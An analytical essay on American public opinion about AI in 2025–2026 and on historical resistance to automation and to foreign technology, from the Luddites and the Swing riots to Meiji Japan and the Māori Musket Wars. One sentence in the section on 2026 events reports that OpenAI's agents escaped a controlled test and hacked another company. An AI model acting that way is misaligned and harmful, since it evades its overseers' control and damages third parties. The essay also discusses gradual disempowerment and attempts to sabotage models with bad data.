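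In an AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% were satisfied with the pace and 8% wanted it faster (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In a Quinnipiac survey, 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected (TechRadar, *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development is*). We would expect this answer if people underestimate exponential growth, but news coverage could also produce it.

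The most dramatic result comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 73% of Americans said in September 2026 that they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk, but a person who thinks the danger very unlikely may still be "somewhat concerned" when a pollster brings it up. In the same survey, 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own.

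### Whether the events of 2026 changed opinion

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company. In September, an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over the danger of extinction. If events like these suddenly change public opinion, polls from before and after should differ.

The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. In it, 39% said that AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest figure since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March. Each poll has a margin of error of about 3 points, if the August sample was of similar size. The margin for the difference between them is then

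√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points

so the rise is within sampling error. Even if nobody had changed their mind, two such polls would differ by 3 points or more about one time in six.

The other comparisons show even less movement:

| Question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives | 55% (March) | 53% (September) |
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August) | 39% (September) |
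| Pew, then AP-NORC: AI is advancing too fast | 63% (February) | 64% (September) |

The last row is only a rough check because it compares two pollsters. YouGov (2026) got 71% for a similar question in May, so changing the pollster can change the result more than seven months of news. YouGov took a less calm view of September, headlining its poll *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). However, YouGov recruits from an opt-in panel, the kind of sample Roser left out.

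These polls could easily have missed a change of two or three points, but they rule out anything like the 14-point rise of 2023. One possible reason there was no such rise is that many of the people the news might have alarmed were already alarmed. Someone who told Quinnipiac in March that AI would do more harm than good could have become far more frightened by September and still given the same answer.

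Opinion has also changed without any obvious trigger. In a Quinnipiac phone poll of 1,397 adults in March 2026, 55% said AI was likely to do harm, up 11 points from April 2025 and well outside sampling error (Birnbaum, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*). Pew's figure rose by only 2 points between its 2025 and 2026 surveys, perhaps because people growing more negative could still choose the middle answer.

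A new survey question can make public opinion seem to have jumped when nobody has measured a change. In April 2026, Chapman University's annual survey of American fears included AI's effects on politics and the economy for the first time, and they ranked third and seventh. The Greek news site Gazzetta reported in *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* that AI had entered the top ten for the first time.

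Party politics may be moving opinion more than accidents do. Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned in 2021 and 2023, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). The parties were level in 2025, and by June 2026, 56% of Democrats were mainly concerned, compared with 49% of Republicans. Trump, who opposes slowing AI down, had returned to the White House in January 2025. Between 2024 and 2026, the share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. Many people's answers seem to depend partly on who is in charge. If so, a future warning about AI might move the two parties in different directions, depending on who gave it.

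### Why use grows while opinion worsens

Americans took up AI quickly over the same years. Pew Research Center found that 44% had used ChatGPT by February 2026, up from 18% in 2023. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025.

People can find AI useful and still expect it to harm society. In Pew's February survey of 5,119 adults, 30% said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it. But 40% expected AI to be bad for society over the next twenty years, and 31% expected it to be bad for them personally. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that more workers thought AI would make their jobs easier than harder, though they tended to expect fewer jobs overall. These views are compatible, because an accountant who finishes the week's work by Wednesday with AI's help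 may well conclude that the firm needs fewer accountants.

Refusing to use AI would also do little to prevent the harms people fear. If one accountant stops using the software and the rest continue, the firm still needs fewer accountants, and the one who stopped is the most likely to lose their job. Someone with these fears may therefore reasonably use AI every day and also vote to restrict it.

It is less clear whether using AI changes how people feel about it. In the Chapman survey, 46% of weekly users feared its effect on politics, compared with 55% of people who never used it. But da Costa's *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which college graduates used AI most and worried most about losing jobs to it. People who dislike AI may avoid it, so neither result shows how using AI affects opinion. Young adults use chatbots more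 than older people do, yet their worry has grown faster.

### Whether worry changes votes

In polls, Americans support strong measures. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. 47% said the companies should slow down, and 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop AI altogether, since most thought the country had to compete with China.

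Saying yes to a pollster requires no sacrifice, and Downs would expect support to soften once people saw what they would have to give up. Raymond Bauer, another social psychologist, gave an example at the 1958 seminar. In the early 1950s most Americans supported a law to lower trade barriers, but the majority disappeared when pollsters asked whether they would support it even if it hurt American firms. Quinnipiac's question about safety standards did mention a drawback, slower AI development, which makes the 86% more impressive. But people who already think AI is moving too fast may not see that as much of a drawback.

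None of these polls shows that worry about AI decides how people vote. AP-NORC found that few Americans thought either party was better at handling the issue, so a worried voter had no obvious candidate to choose. The same poll found that 67% disapproved of Trump's performance on AI, but many of them would presumably have disapproved of his performance on any issue. Pollsters could better measure how much AI matters to voters by asking what the country's most important problem is and counting how many people mention AI unprompted.

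Politicians may respond more to a small group that cares intensely. Bauer said 90% of the letters to Congress about trade had favoured protection, although most of the public told pollsters they opposed it. The Sputnik laws also passed without widespread public fear. Americans in 2026 told pollsters they were very worried about AI, but by late September Congress had done little about it. Local campaigns give worried people something more definite to fight. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% opposed building AI data centres in their own community, where residents can press the officials who decide.

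## How people resist when their work is threatened

People who fear losing their living to a machine can vote, but some have also gone on strike, refused to work with the machine, or smashed it. Far more often, people have complained and looked for another job.

Resistance is most likely when losses fall heavily on a small group, arrive quickly and come without compensation. In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups have an advantage. If a machine saves a million customers a penny each and costs a hundred workers £100 each, the total gains equal the total losses, but only the workers have enough at stake individually to attend a meeting about it. The workers must also be able to organise, which is easier if they know one another and can halt something valuable by refusing to work.

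Another economist, Albert Hirschman, called protest "voice" and leaving "exit". People with a good way out have less reason to protest.

### The Luddites

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machinery in the 1810s, mostly in 1811 and 1812. They claimed to follow a General Ludd, who did not exist. Their complaints were more specific than the general dislike of technology that "Luddite" now describes.

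The attacks began in Nottinghamshire, where knitters made stockings on a type of frame more than two centuries old. They accepted the frame itself but objected to employers who used wide frames to make cheap stockings cut from a sheet of cloth, hired people who had not served an apprenticeship, and paid less than the usual rates. Bands of men broke these employers' frames and often left other employers' frames alone.

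In Yorkshire, skilled croppers, who trimmed woollen cloth with heavy shears, attacked machines that did the same job with far less labour. In Lancashire and Cheshire, Luddites attacked steam-powered looms, among other targets. Only some Luddites attacked new machines, and even they were mainly defending their pay and trade.

Before they broke machines, croppers had asked Parliament to enforce old laws that protected their trade, but Parliament repealed those laws in 1809. It had also banned unions. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot", because workers who could not legally strike could still make it expensive for an employer to ignore them.

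The government responded with force. In 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and about 12,000 soldiers went to the affected counties. That April, defenders of a Yorkshire mill fired on more than a hundred attackers and fatally wounded two. A few weeks later, croppers shot and killed William Horsfall, who owned another mill. In January 1813 the authorities in York hanged 17 men.

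Some Nottinghamshire employers raised wages for a while, but the machines kept spreading. Britain had roughly 2,400 power looms in 1813 and about 100,000 twenty years later.

### The Swing riots

The largest wave of unrest in English history came from farm labourers. In winter, many of them threshed grain by hand, beating it with a flail to loosen it from the husks. This work could provide half of a labourer's winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine multiplied each worker's output by about five, and a water-powered one by about ten.

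More than 3,000 riots broke out between 1830 and 1832. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2019), labourers burned farmhouses, drove out poor relief officials, and sent landlords threatening letters signed by an imaginary Captain Swing. They attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone.

In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They located the machines using old farming surveys and newspaper advertisements for farm sales, which often mentioned a machine. Across 9,674 parishes, riots occurred in 13.6% of those with no recorded machine and 26.1% of those with at least one.

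That comparison could understate the machines' effect on rioting, because farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying them. It could also overstate the effect if some parishes had both more machines and more riots for another reason.

Caprettini and Voth therefore used the soil. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers preferred to grow wheat on light soil instead of heavy clay. Since angry labourers could not change a parish's soil, differences in machine use that came from the soil work somewhat like an experiment. Compared with a parish that had no heavy soil, a parish with nothing else had on average 0.033 fewer recorded machines and 0.214 fewer riots. Dividing one by the other gives the effect of a machine:

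0.214 ÷ 0.033 ≈ 6.5 riots per machine

This method, called instrumental variables, works only if soil affected riots solely through the machines. Parishes with light soil had not been more violent before 1830, which supports this assumption. But it doesn't rule out something that hit wheat-growing areas for the first time in 1830, such as a bad wheat harvest.

The figure of 6.5 is also too high for a typical machine, because the records missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those parishes had appeared in the advertisements. If the records included about one machine in nine everywhere, the effect of each machine would be closer to 0.7 riots. This rough estimate is still more than twice the number of riots in the average parish.

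The riots clearly had other causes besides machines. About nine in ten rioting parishes had no recorded machine. Missing records explain some of this, but the harvest had also been poor, people had heard about revolutions in France and Belgium, and riots spread from village to village.

In parishes near manufacturing towns, where labourers could look for other work, the link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong as in parishes further away. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land where poor families had kept animals. Caprettini and Voth call these comparisons suggestive because they could not use the soil method for them, but the results are what Hirschman's idea of exit would predict.

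The army ended the riots, and a special court passed 252 death sentences. The government carried out 19 of them and shipped hundreds of other men to Australia. Even so, the labourers may have achieved more than the Luddites. An earlier version of Caprettini and Voth's study, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in areas that had rioted. The main text of the published article does not repeat this claim, and those areas may have been falling behind for other reasons. But Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in their history of the riots that threshing machines did not return on the old scale.

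England had a welfare system at the time, but it was already under strain. Voth told the American Economic Association that welfare matters more as technology destroys more jobs, because it lets a society accept a useful machine without ruining the people it replaces.

### The telephone operators

Automation can also remove a very common job without any revolt. In 1920 thousands of American women worked as telephone operators, connecting calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Most worked for AT&T, then the country's largest employer. Over the next twenty years, the company replaced operators with mechanical switches in more than half its network.

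AT&T replaced its manual switchboards with dial equipment one city or exchange at a time. Preparing an exchange took two or three years, but the changeover took only a few minutes. Workers cut the wires to the old switchboard and connected the new equipment, and callers began to dial numbers themselves. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses the differences in timing between cities to measure the effects. Lawrence, Massachusetts, for example, switched in 1924, and the similar town of Lowell, ten miles away, switched in 1939. After a city switched, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50–80%.

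The women who already had these jobs suffered most. Feigenbaum and Gross compared them with operators in cities that had not switched, and with similar working women in their own neighbourhoods. Ten years later, the women whose cities had switched were less likely to still be operators, or to be working at all. Those who worked were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Older women were especially likely to have left the workforce.

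Young women who reached working age after the change did much better, and were just as likely to have a job as earlier groups had been. More of them became typists and secretaries, jobs that paid about as well, while others took lower-paid work in places such as restaurants. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that wages in general had fallen much, although wage records from the period are limited.

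Feigenbaum and Gross favour the explanation that employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries before. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression. In a shorter account, they add that people at the time wrongly feared these entry-level opportunities had gone for good.

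Feigenbaum and Gross did not study protest, so explaining the lack of a revolt is partly guesswork. High staff turnover must have helped. AT&T reported turnover of up to 40% a year in its own memos. At that rate, an exchange with 100 operators that stopped hiring would have 60 left after one year, 36 after two and 22 after three. The company expected to need up to 80% fewer operators in large cities. It needed a full staff until the last day of the preparation period, but it could have replaced those who left with temporary workers and made nearly the whole cut without dismissing permanent staff.

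Telephone operators had also lost much of their ability to organise. In 1919 about 8,000 of them went on strike, stopped telephone service across most of New England for nearly a week, and won a pay rise. By the early 1920s, company-run unions had replaced the independent ones. Because AT&T switched to automatic dialling one city at a time, operators across the country never lost their jobs all at once.

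### Young workers and AI

AI has not yet put large numbers of Americans out of work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no economy-wide loss of jobs up to June 2026. Its sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month and comes from the records of ADP, a company that handles payroll for many American firms.

They did find a gap among the youngest workers. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and divided them into five groups. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of employees aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (89% of its November 2022 level instead of 110%). Older workers had no comparable gap.

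Most of the gap came from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. The gap was concentrated in jobs where people mainly use AI to do a task for them, while employment was flat or rising in jobs where they mainly use it to help them do the task.

Critics have offered other explanations. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates, which began rising in March 2022 and may have discouraged hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by comparing the most and least exposed occupations while allowing for other differences between them:

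| What the comparison allows for | Change in young workers' employment, most exposed jobs relative to least exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the gap, and adjusting for remote work changes it only a little, though Lambert and Schindler found in different data that remote work explained much more. Adjusting for education halves the gap, and adjusting for all three leaves a gap small enough to be due to chance. But adjusting for education may also remove some of AI's real effect, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from books.

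Employment in the exposed jobs had also boomed during the pandemic, so some decline was likely. But by late 2022 it had returned to about its earlier position relative to other jobs, and it then kept falling for more than three years, longer than a simple correction should have lasted.

Another reason for caution is that between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed jobs fell behind by 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 in a national survey. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. That start date fits somewhat poorly with AI as the cause, since ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year. AI probably explains part of the gap, but nobody can say how much, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured its effect.

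When telephone exchanges were automated, the existing operators suffered, while the young women who came after them found other jobs. AI has so far had almost the opposite effect, with experienced workers mostly keeping their jobs and newcomers having trouble getting in. Growth in jobs less exposed to AI has made up for most of the loss, and total employment of people aged 22 to 25 has fallen by only about 2%.

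Organised resistance is less likely when AI leads firms to hire fewer graduates rather than dismiss existing staff. A graduate who never gets hired has no colleagues to organise with and no work to withhold, and may not know whether AI was the reason. Experienced staff dismissed in large numbers would be more likely to resist, because they know one another, understand the business and have mortgages to pay.

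### Contract clauses and data centres

Workers with strong unions have won some protection from AI. Hollywood screenwriters struck for almost five months in 2023. Pay was a large part of the dispute, but their new contract also bars studios from making them use AI or treating its output as a writer's work. American video game performers struck from July 2024 until June 2025. Their contract requires a company to get a performer's consent before making a digital copy of them, and lets the performer suspend that consent during a later strike.

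Dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts of the United States stopped work for three days in October 2024, and the contract they approved in February 2025 kept a ban on fully automated terminals. These workers could halt expensive operations, and employers could not quickly replace them. But their contracts only control how particular employers use automation and don't slow the development of AI.

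Opponents of data centres come closer to doing that, because AI companies need the buildings to train and run their models. The drawbacks of a data centre, like the Luddites' losses, fall mainly on a small group. Neighbours worry about noise, water and electricity bills, while most of the customers live elsewhere. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large project after residents protested, and the developer tried to go ahead outside the city. That October, Microsoft gave up a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, and said it would look for another in the area.

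Data Center Watch, a project run by an AI security firm, estimated that local opposition had blocked or delayed $98 billion in American data center projects between late March and June 2025. Delayed projects may still go ahead, so opponents stopped much less than that. Many of them are worried about their water and bills, and might not object to the same data center in another state.

### Whether the expectation of AI could cause a break

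These conflicts are small compared with the Swing riots, but the philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks a much larger one could come before powerful AI does. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he separates two events that people usually treat as one. A technological singularity is the arrival of AI so capable that it transforms the world. A "social singularity" is a sudden break in how society behaves because people expect that arrival.

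He starts from the fact that people respond to what they believe is happening. In a bank run, for example, customers' fear can bring down even a sound bank. If many people come to believe that AI will soon take their work or their lives, they may strike, riot or elect a government that shuts the companies down. The prediction of powerful AI could then keep it from being built. Or people might fail to stop it, and society would face both the backlash and powerful AI.

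Jedlička imagines society dividing into "AI-loyalists", including everyone whose income depends on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", including people who have lost their work or independence to AI. He points to early signs of the second camp, such as hunger strikes against AI companies in 2025 and attempts to sabotage AI models by feeding them bad data. He also thinks skilled professionals will be better at organising than earlier victims of automation.

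He is arguing against gradual disempowerment, a view that Jan Kulveit and colleagues set out in 2025. They think people could lose control of their future without any sudden takeover by AI. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, buy things and fight. As AI takes over these roles, institutions would have less reason to serve them. Each step might look sensible at the time, since a company that replaces its managers with AI may make more money.

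Jedlička objects that people in these scenarios are mostly passive. Every feedback loop in them makes things worse, and none leads people to resist, although people have often resisted disruptive change.

This is a fair criticism, but his historical examples don't fully support his theory. A social singularity requires people to act on a prediction, whereas the Luddites and the Swing rioters attacked machines that were already taking their work. Telephone operators did not rise up, even though newspapers announced the changeovers in advance. The screenwriters are a better example because they demanded rules on AI before many of them had lost work to it, but they already had a union and a contract to negotiate.

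It would also be hard to tell whether Jedlička was right. He says a social singularity must be a response strong enough to redirect AI, which excludes ordinary protest and regulatory delay, but he does not say how strong that is. He also accepts that nobody can predict when it would come, and that society might follow the gradual path for a long time before a sudden revolt. Almost any course of events short of total passivity would therefore fit his account.

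Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires only that people lack the power to change anything, even if they are unhappy. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. If AI could do their jobs, the employer wouldn't have to give in even if they stayed out for a year. People who depended on AI for their income, medical care or company would also have a lot to lose by fighting it. Jedlička's loyalists are an example.

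Repression might become easier too. In 1812 the British government needed thousands of soldiers to control a few counties, and soldiers can refuse orders. A government with automated surveillance and weapons would need far fewer people to obey it. Jedlička himself says a failed revolt can strengthen the people in power and delay change for decades.

Even revolts that governments fail to crush quickly may not stop a technology. The power loom spread despite the Luddites. The Swing rioters may have kept threshing machines out of some villages, but that would have worked because a threshing machine has to be on the farm. A country that drove out its AI companies could still face AI built elsewhere. Jedlička expects the United States, China and Europe to take different paths, which makes a revolt in one of them less likely to stop AI in the others.

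Each view may be right about a different period. While companies still need workers, voters and building permits, organised people can win a lot, probably more than the gradual view implies. If those needs disappear, resistance will become much harder, and Jedlička says too little about how people would overcome that.

Resistance has also tended to come late. Andrew Meikle invented the threshing machine in 1786, it began to spread faster after 1810, and the riots started in 1830. A hard takeoff would leave far less time between the first job losses and the last. People who waited until AI had taken their jobs would almost certainly be too late to influence it, so any effective revolt would have to begin earlier, when people expected to lose their jobs but still had them.

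## What happened when a stronger technology arrived from outside

English farm labourers watched threshing machines spread for decades before they rioted. A society can face a much larger change all at once if foreigners arrive with a technology they have already developed. This happened to Japan, China, the Yir Yoront of northern Australia and the Māori of New Zealand, with very different results.

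### What Japan knew before Perry came

On 8 July 1853, Commodore Perry arrived near Edo (now Tokyo) with four warships, two of them steam-powered. He delivered a letter demanding that Japan open its ports, said he would come back for the answer, and left after nine days. For two centuries, the shogunate, Japan's military government, had allowed no Europeans to trade in the country except the Dutch, at Nagasaki.

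The Dutch supplied news as well as goods. Matsukata, in *From the Threat of Roman Catholicism to the Shadow of Western Imperialism*, explains that they took on this task in 1641, when the shogunate mainly wanted warning of Portuguese or Spanish attacks. Two hundred years later they were reporting on Britain's war with China, and that news led the shogunate to stop ordering its coastal forces to fire on foreign ships.

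In 1844 the Dutch wrote to Japan advising it to relax its limits on trade, because steamships had made its isolation dangerous. Meyers's *Commodore Perry Notes*, summarising the official history of Perry's expedition, says the government replied that it had no wish to change its ancient laws. It also told the Dutch never to send such a letter again. The Dutch still warned Japan about Perry's voyage well before he arrived, according to Dejima Tokyo's *Jan Hendrik Donker Curtius*.

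So the shogunate had known about the general danger for nine years and about this fleet for about one. It asked the Dutch for seven warships, many firearms and military books only after seeing the ships. Lack of information can't explain the delay. Officials could always find a reason to wait, because defences were expensive, opening the country would have angered many powerful lords, and the Dutch had commercial reasons for offering advice.

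The reports still proved useful once Perry had forced officials to act. Officials knew how badly China had done against British ships and where to buy ships of their own. Perry returned in February 1854 with a fleet that *The Black Ships Shock* puts at nine vessels and more than 2,000 men, and the officials negotiated. The two sides signed a treaty on 31 March, less than nine months after his first visit, without a battle.

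### Fifteen years of conflict, then reform

The treaty settled little inside Japan. The shogunate had asked the lords for their opinions, which it rarely did, and they disagreed about whether to fight, trade or play for time. In 1856 the Dutch commissioner warned in a letter that continued seclusion would lead to war with the major powers (Far Outliers, *Dutch Urge Japan to Open, 1856*, 2021, drawing on a biography of the Meiji emperor). Two years later the shogunate's chief minister accepted a much broader trade treaty without the emperor's approval. He punished his critics, and in 1860 a group of samurai assassinated him.

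Many samurai wanted to restore the emperor's authority and drive the foreigners out. Western ships bombarded the domains of Satsuma and Chōshū in 1863 and 1864, and the domains learned how hard it would be to expel the foreigners. Both had their own armies and revenues, and they began buying Western weapons. In 1866 they allied against the shogunate. The last shogun gave up power in 1867, and the emperor's supporters won the civil war that followed.

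The new government acted quickly. In 1871 it abolished the domains and replaced them with prefectures under central control. It announced compulsory schooling in 1872, and in 1873 it introduced conscription and a new land tax. In 1876 it ended the samurai's hereditary stipends. Peasants rioted against several of these measures. Former samurai in Satsuma rebelled in 1877, but the new conscript army defeated them.

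Japan's transformation was famously fast, yet eighteen years passed between Perry's first visit and the end of the domains. The economy took longer to change. *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025) found that 80% of Japan's exports were still raw or unprocessed goods in 1883, and that the share of manufactured goods tripled to about 60% by 1896.

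### How Japan learned to copy

Juhász and colleagues think the delay came largely from a lack of technical books in Japanese. They searched library catalogues and estimated that 84% of the world's technical books in 1870 were in English, French, German or Italian. A Japanese mill owner could buy a British machine but could not read how to run the factory around it. Translators struggled because Japanese had no words for many of the parts and processes.

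The Japanese government paid for technical dictionaries and then for translations, and 74% of the translators were government employees. By 1890 Japanese ranked third among the world's languages for the number of technical books, behind only English and French.

To test whether the books mattered, Juhász and colleagues compared the words in each industry's technical manuals with the words in British patents from 1780 to 1852. Textile manuals shared many words with the patents, while charcoal-making manuals shared few. If a lack of access to British knowledge was holding Japan back, industries like textiles should have grown faster than industries like charcoal-making once people could read about the new methods.

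Exports grew about 12 percentage points a year faster in an industry one standard deviation higher on this measure of similarity. The pattern appeared in Japan only after the translations, and it did not appear in poorer countries without such books. This timing does not prove that the books caused the faster growth, because other reforms may have needed until the 1880s to take effect and could have helped the same industries. But railways and modern banks had spread to many countries that did not industrialise, so the books are a better explanation of why Japan was different.

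### Why China did not reform sooner

China had seen a much more violent demonstration than Japan. In the First Opium War of 1839–42, British ships, some of them steam-powered, defeated Chinese forces along the coast and up the Yangtze. The ruling Qing dynasty had to give up Hong Kong and open five ports to foreign trade.

The court knew little about Britain. During the war it asked whether China was in regular contact with the country, according to Chiculture, a Hong Kong educational site. Lin Zexu, the official whose campaign against opium had led to the fighting, ordered a translation of a British work on geography. The scholar Wei Yuan used such material for a large treatise on foreign countries. Columbia University's *From Reform to Revolution, 1842 to 1911* recounts that in 1842 he blamed the defeat on the West's better military technology and called for China to build ships, make weapons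 and learn foreign techniques.

Wei's advice was clear, but the Qing did not begin a serious programme of this kind until 1861. According to Mitchell, the later reformer Feng Guifen thought only one sentence of the treatise was correct, the one about learning the barbarians' strong techniques. Readers in Japan took up the treatise soon after Perry's visit.

Officials in Beijing could dismiss the defeat more easily than officials in Edo could dismiss Perry's ships. The war had threatened the coast and ended with concessions on trade, and the dynasty had survived foreign invaders before. The government then faced the Taiping Rebellion of 1850–64, a civil war that killed perhaps twenty million people, and for part of that time it was also fighting Britain and France. It was struggling to survive and had little time for schools and railways.

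Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng (2018), in *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence*, offer an explanation based on size. In their model, a small state under threat has too few resources, so its regions gain by pooling them under one government. A very large state has more resources but struggles to direct them from one place. If enemies appear on several frontiers, it can respond faster by giving its provinces more power, although this makes national reform harder.

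This describes China fairly well. Its dangerous enemies had traditionally come from the northern steppe, and it had built a centralised government to deal with them. Now Britain threatened the southern coast while Russia pressed from the north, and in 1858 China gave Russia 600,000 square kilometres partly to avoid fighting on both sides. As late as 1874, senior officials were still arguing over whether to spend more on land or sea defences. During the rebellion the court had also let provincial leaders raise their own armies, and never fully regained control over them.

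The central government was also small for such a large country. Sng and Moriguchi argue in *Asia's Little Divergence* that a ruler can't closely watch officials across a vast territory. Keeping taxes low limited how much those officials could extort, but it also left less money for reform.

Koyama and colleagues also apply their model to other countries, including Korea, Vietnam and the Ottoman Empire, which makes it less likely that they simply designed it to fit China and Japan. But the Taiping war could explain much of China's delay regardless of the country's size, and some historians give more weight to a change in beliefs among Japan's leaders.

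After 1861, China's Self-Strengthening programme built arsenals, shipyards and foreign-language schools. Feng argued that China had to be able to make, repair and use ships itself, not just buy them. Reform was still mostly limited to military technology. Conservatives called reformers traitors, and in 1877, amid local unrest, the authorities tore up China's first working railway, which was less than 15 kilometres long.

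Japan defeated China in 1894–95, and people have judged China's whole self-strengthening programme by that result. *Naval Warfare and the Refraction of China's Self-Strengthening Reforms* (Elman, 2004) argues that the defeat made earlier efforts look more hopeless than they were. China had modern ships by then, though its state was not able to use them well. The court did not announce reforms comparable to Japan's until 1901, almost sixty years after the Opium War, and the dynasty fell eleven years later.

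### Steel axes among the Yir Yoront

"Steel Axes for Stone Age Australians" (1952), by the American anthropologist Lauriston Sharp, describes a much quieter disruption than the one foreign navies brought to the Japanese and Chinese states. In the 1930s Sharp had worked with the Yir Yoront and their neighbours, Aboriginal hunter-gatherers on the western side of Cape York Peninsula. Missionaries there were handing out steel axes (really hatchets) as gifts and wages.

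*Of acts and axes* (Taylor, 1984) describes Sharp's argument in detail. The stone for the old axes came from quarries about 650 kilometres to the south. Men got it from trading partners, usually at large ceremonies, in exchange for spears tipped with stingray barbs. Only men made and owned axes, but women used them too. A woman or a young man who needed an axe had to borrow it from an older male relative, so each loan reminded both people of their relative status.

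Steel axes cut better than stone ones, and nobody had to trade for stone to make them. Men therefore needed their trading partners less and had less reason to attend the ceremonies. Missionaries also gave axes to women, young men and even children. Older men, who often distrusted the missionaries and stayed away, sometimes had to borrow axes from people who had always borrowed theirs.

The last part of Sharp's argument was about belief. Myths linked the stone axe to a particular clan, but no myth explained the steel one. Sharp thought the Yir Yoront would be unable to fit so many new objects into a world that their myths described as fixed since the beginning. He predicted that they would abandon these beliefs altogether and that widespread anxiety or apathy would result.

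In 1968 Taylor began fieldwork at Edward River, a settlement that included some Yir Yoront and several neighbouring groups. Taylor reports in *Goods and Gods* that adults and children could still name the creatures and objects that their myths linked to their clans, and that people still treated the land as full of supernatural powers. Men still owned the axes, and women still had to borrow them.

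The people had changed their myths to explain the newcomers. In one old story, two brothers set fire to a large grass shelter while others slept inside. Someone had apparently added that the first to escape, who were unburnt, were white people, and that those with worse burns were the ancestors of other peoples. When no local myth explained something, such as the wild pig, they assumed that white people had a story for it.

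Taylor argues that Sharp was wrong to treat the myths as a complete catalogue of the world. Sharp had listed more than 220 totems (the things that myths associate with a clan) for one clan of about forty people. If the other 25 clans had lists of similar length, there would be around 5,000 items and no obvious place for a new one. But Taylor could not find lists nearly that long, and people did not expect their own clans to account for everything.

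Most Yir Yoront lived at another settlement, so the evidence from Edward River is an imperfect test of what happened to them. It also doesn't mean people came through unharmed. The last initiation ceremony at Edward River took place in 1946, and by 1988 the community had serious problems with alcohol and violence. Missionaries, and later government officials, ran the settlement. People had kept many of their beliefs but lost much of their power to govern themselves.

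The axe was a small part of that loss. In 1864 armed stockmen driving cattle through the region killed at least thirty Aboriginal people in a single clash. From the 1880s settlers took land for cattle stations, and stockmen reportedly kidnapped children to work on them. The people handing out axes belonged to a society that was also taking the land. An account that begins with a useful gift can make colonisation look like an accidental effect of technology.

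Control over supply mattered elsewhere too. *The revolution of the ax* describes how the Mojos of Bolivia, formerly peaceful farmers, hunted slaves for the Spanish in exchange for iron tools. The Conibos of the Ucayali river threatened to kill a missionary unless he stopped giving tools to others, because they wanted a monopoly.

### The Musket Wars

European traders brought muskets to New Zealand in the early nineteenth century. The tribes of the north, where most ships called, got them first, and this unequal access led to thousands of Māori deaths.

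The guns did not bring immediate victory. In 1807 or 1808 the northern Ngāpuhi took some muskets into battle against the Ngāti Whātua, who ambushed them with traditional weapons and won. Early guns frightened enemies more than they harmed them. Keane explains in *Musket wars* that the guns were often of poor quality and that their owners had too little powder to practise.

In 1821 the Ngāpuhi leader Hongi Hika came back from Sydney with hundreds of muskets, and over the next few years he attacked one tribe after another. At Mātakitaki in 1822, his force of about 3,000 warriors heavily defeated some 5,000 people sheltering in fortified villages, according to RNZ's *The Musket Wars*. The defenders had hardly any muskets, and their larger numbers and strong walls gave them little protection.

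Other tribes hurried to buy muskets of their own. In 1820 one musket cost 200 baskets of potatoes or up to 15 pigs, so whole communities had to grow food for sale. Prices later fell. Tribes learned to fire in volleys and to build forts with trenches behind the inner fence, and they hung bundles of green flax to deaden enemy shot.

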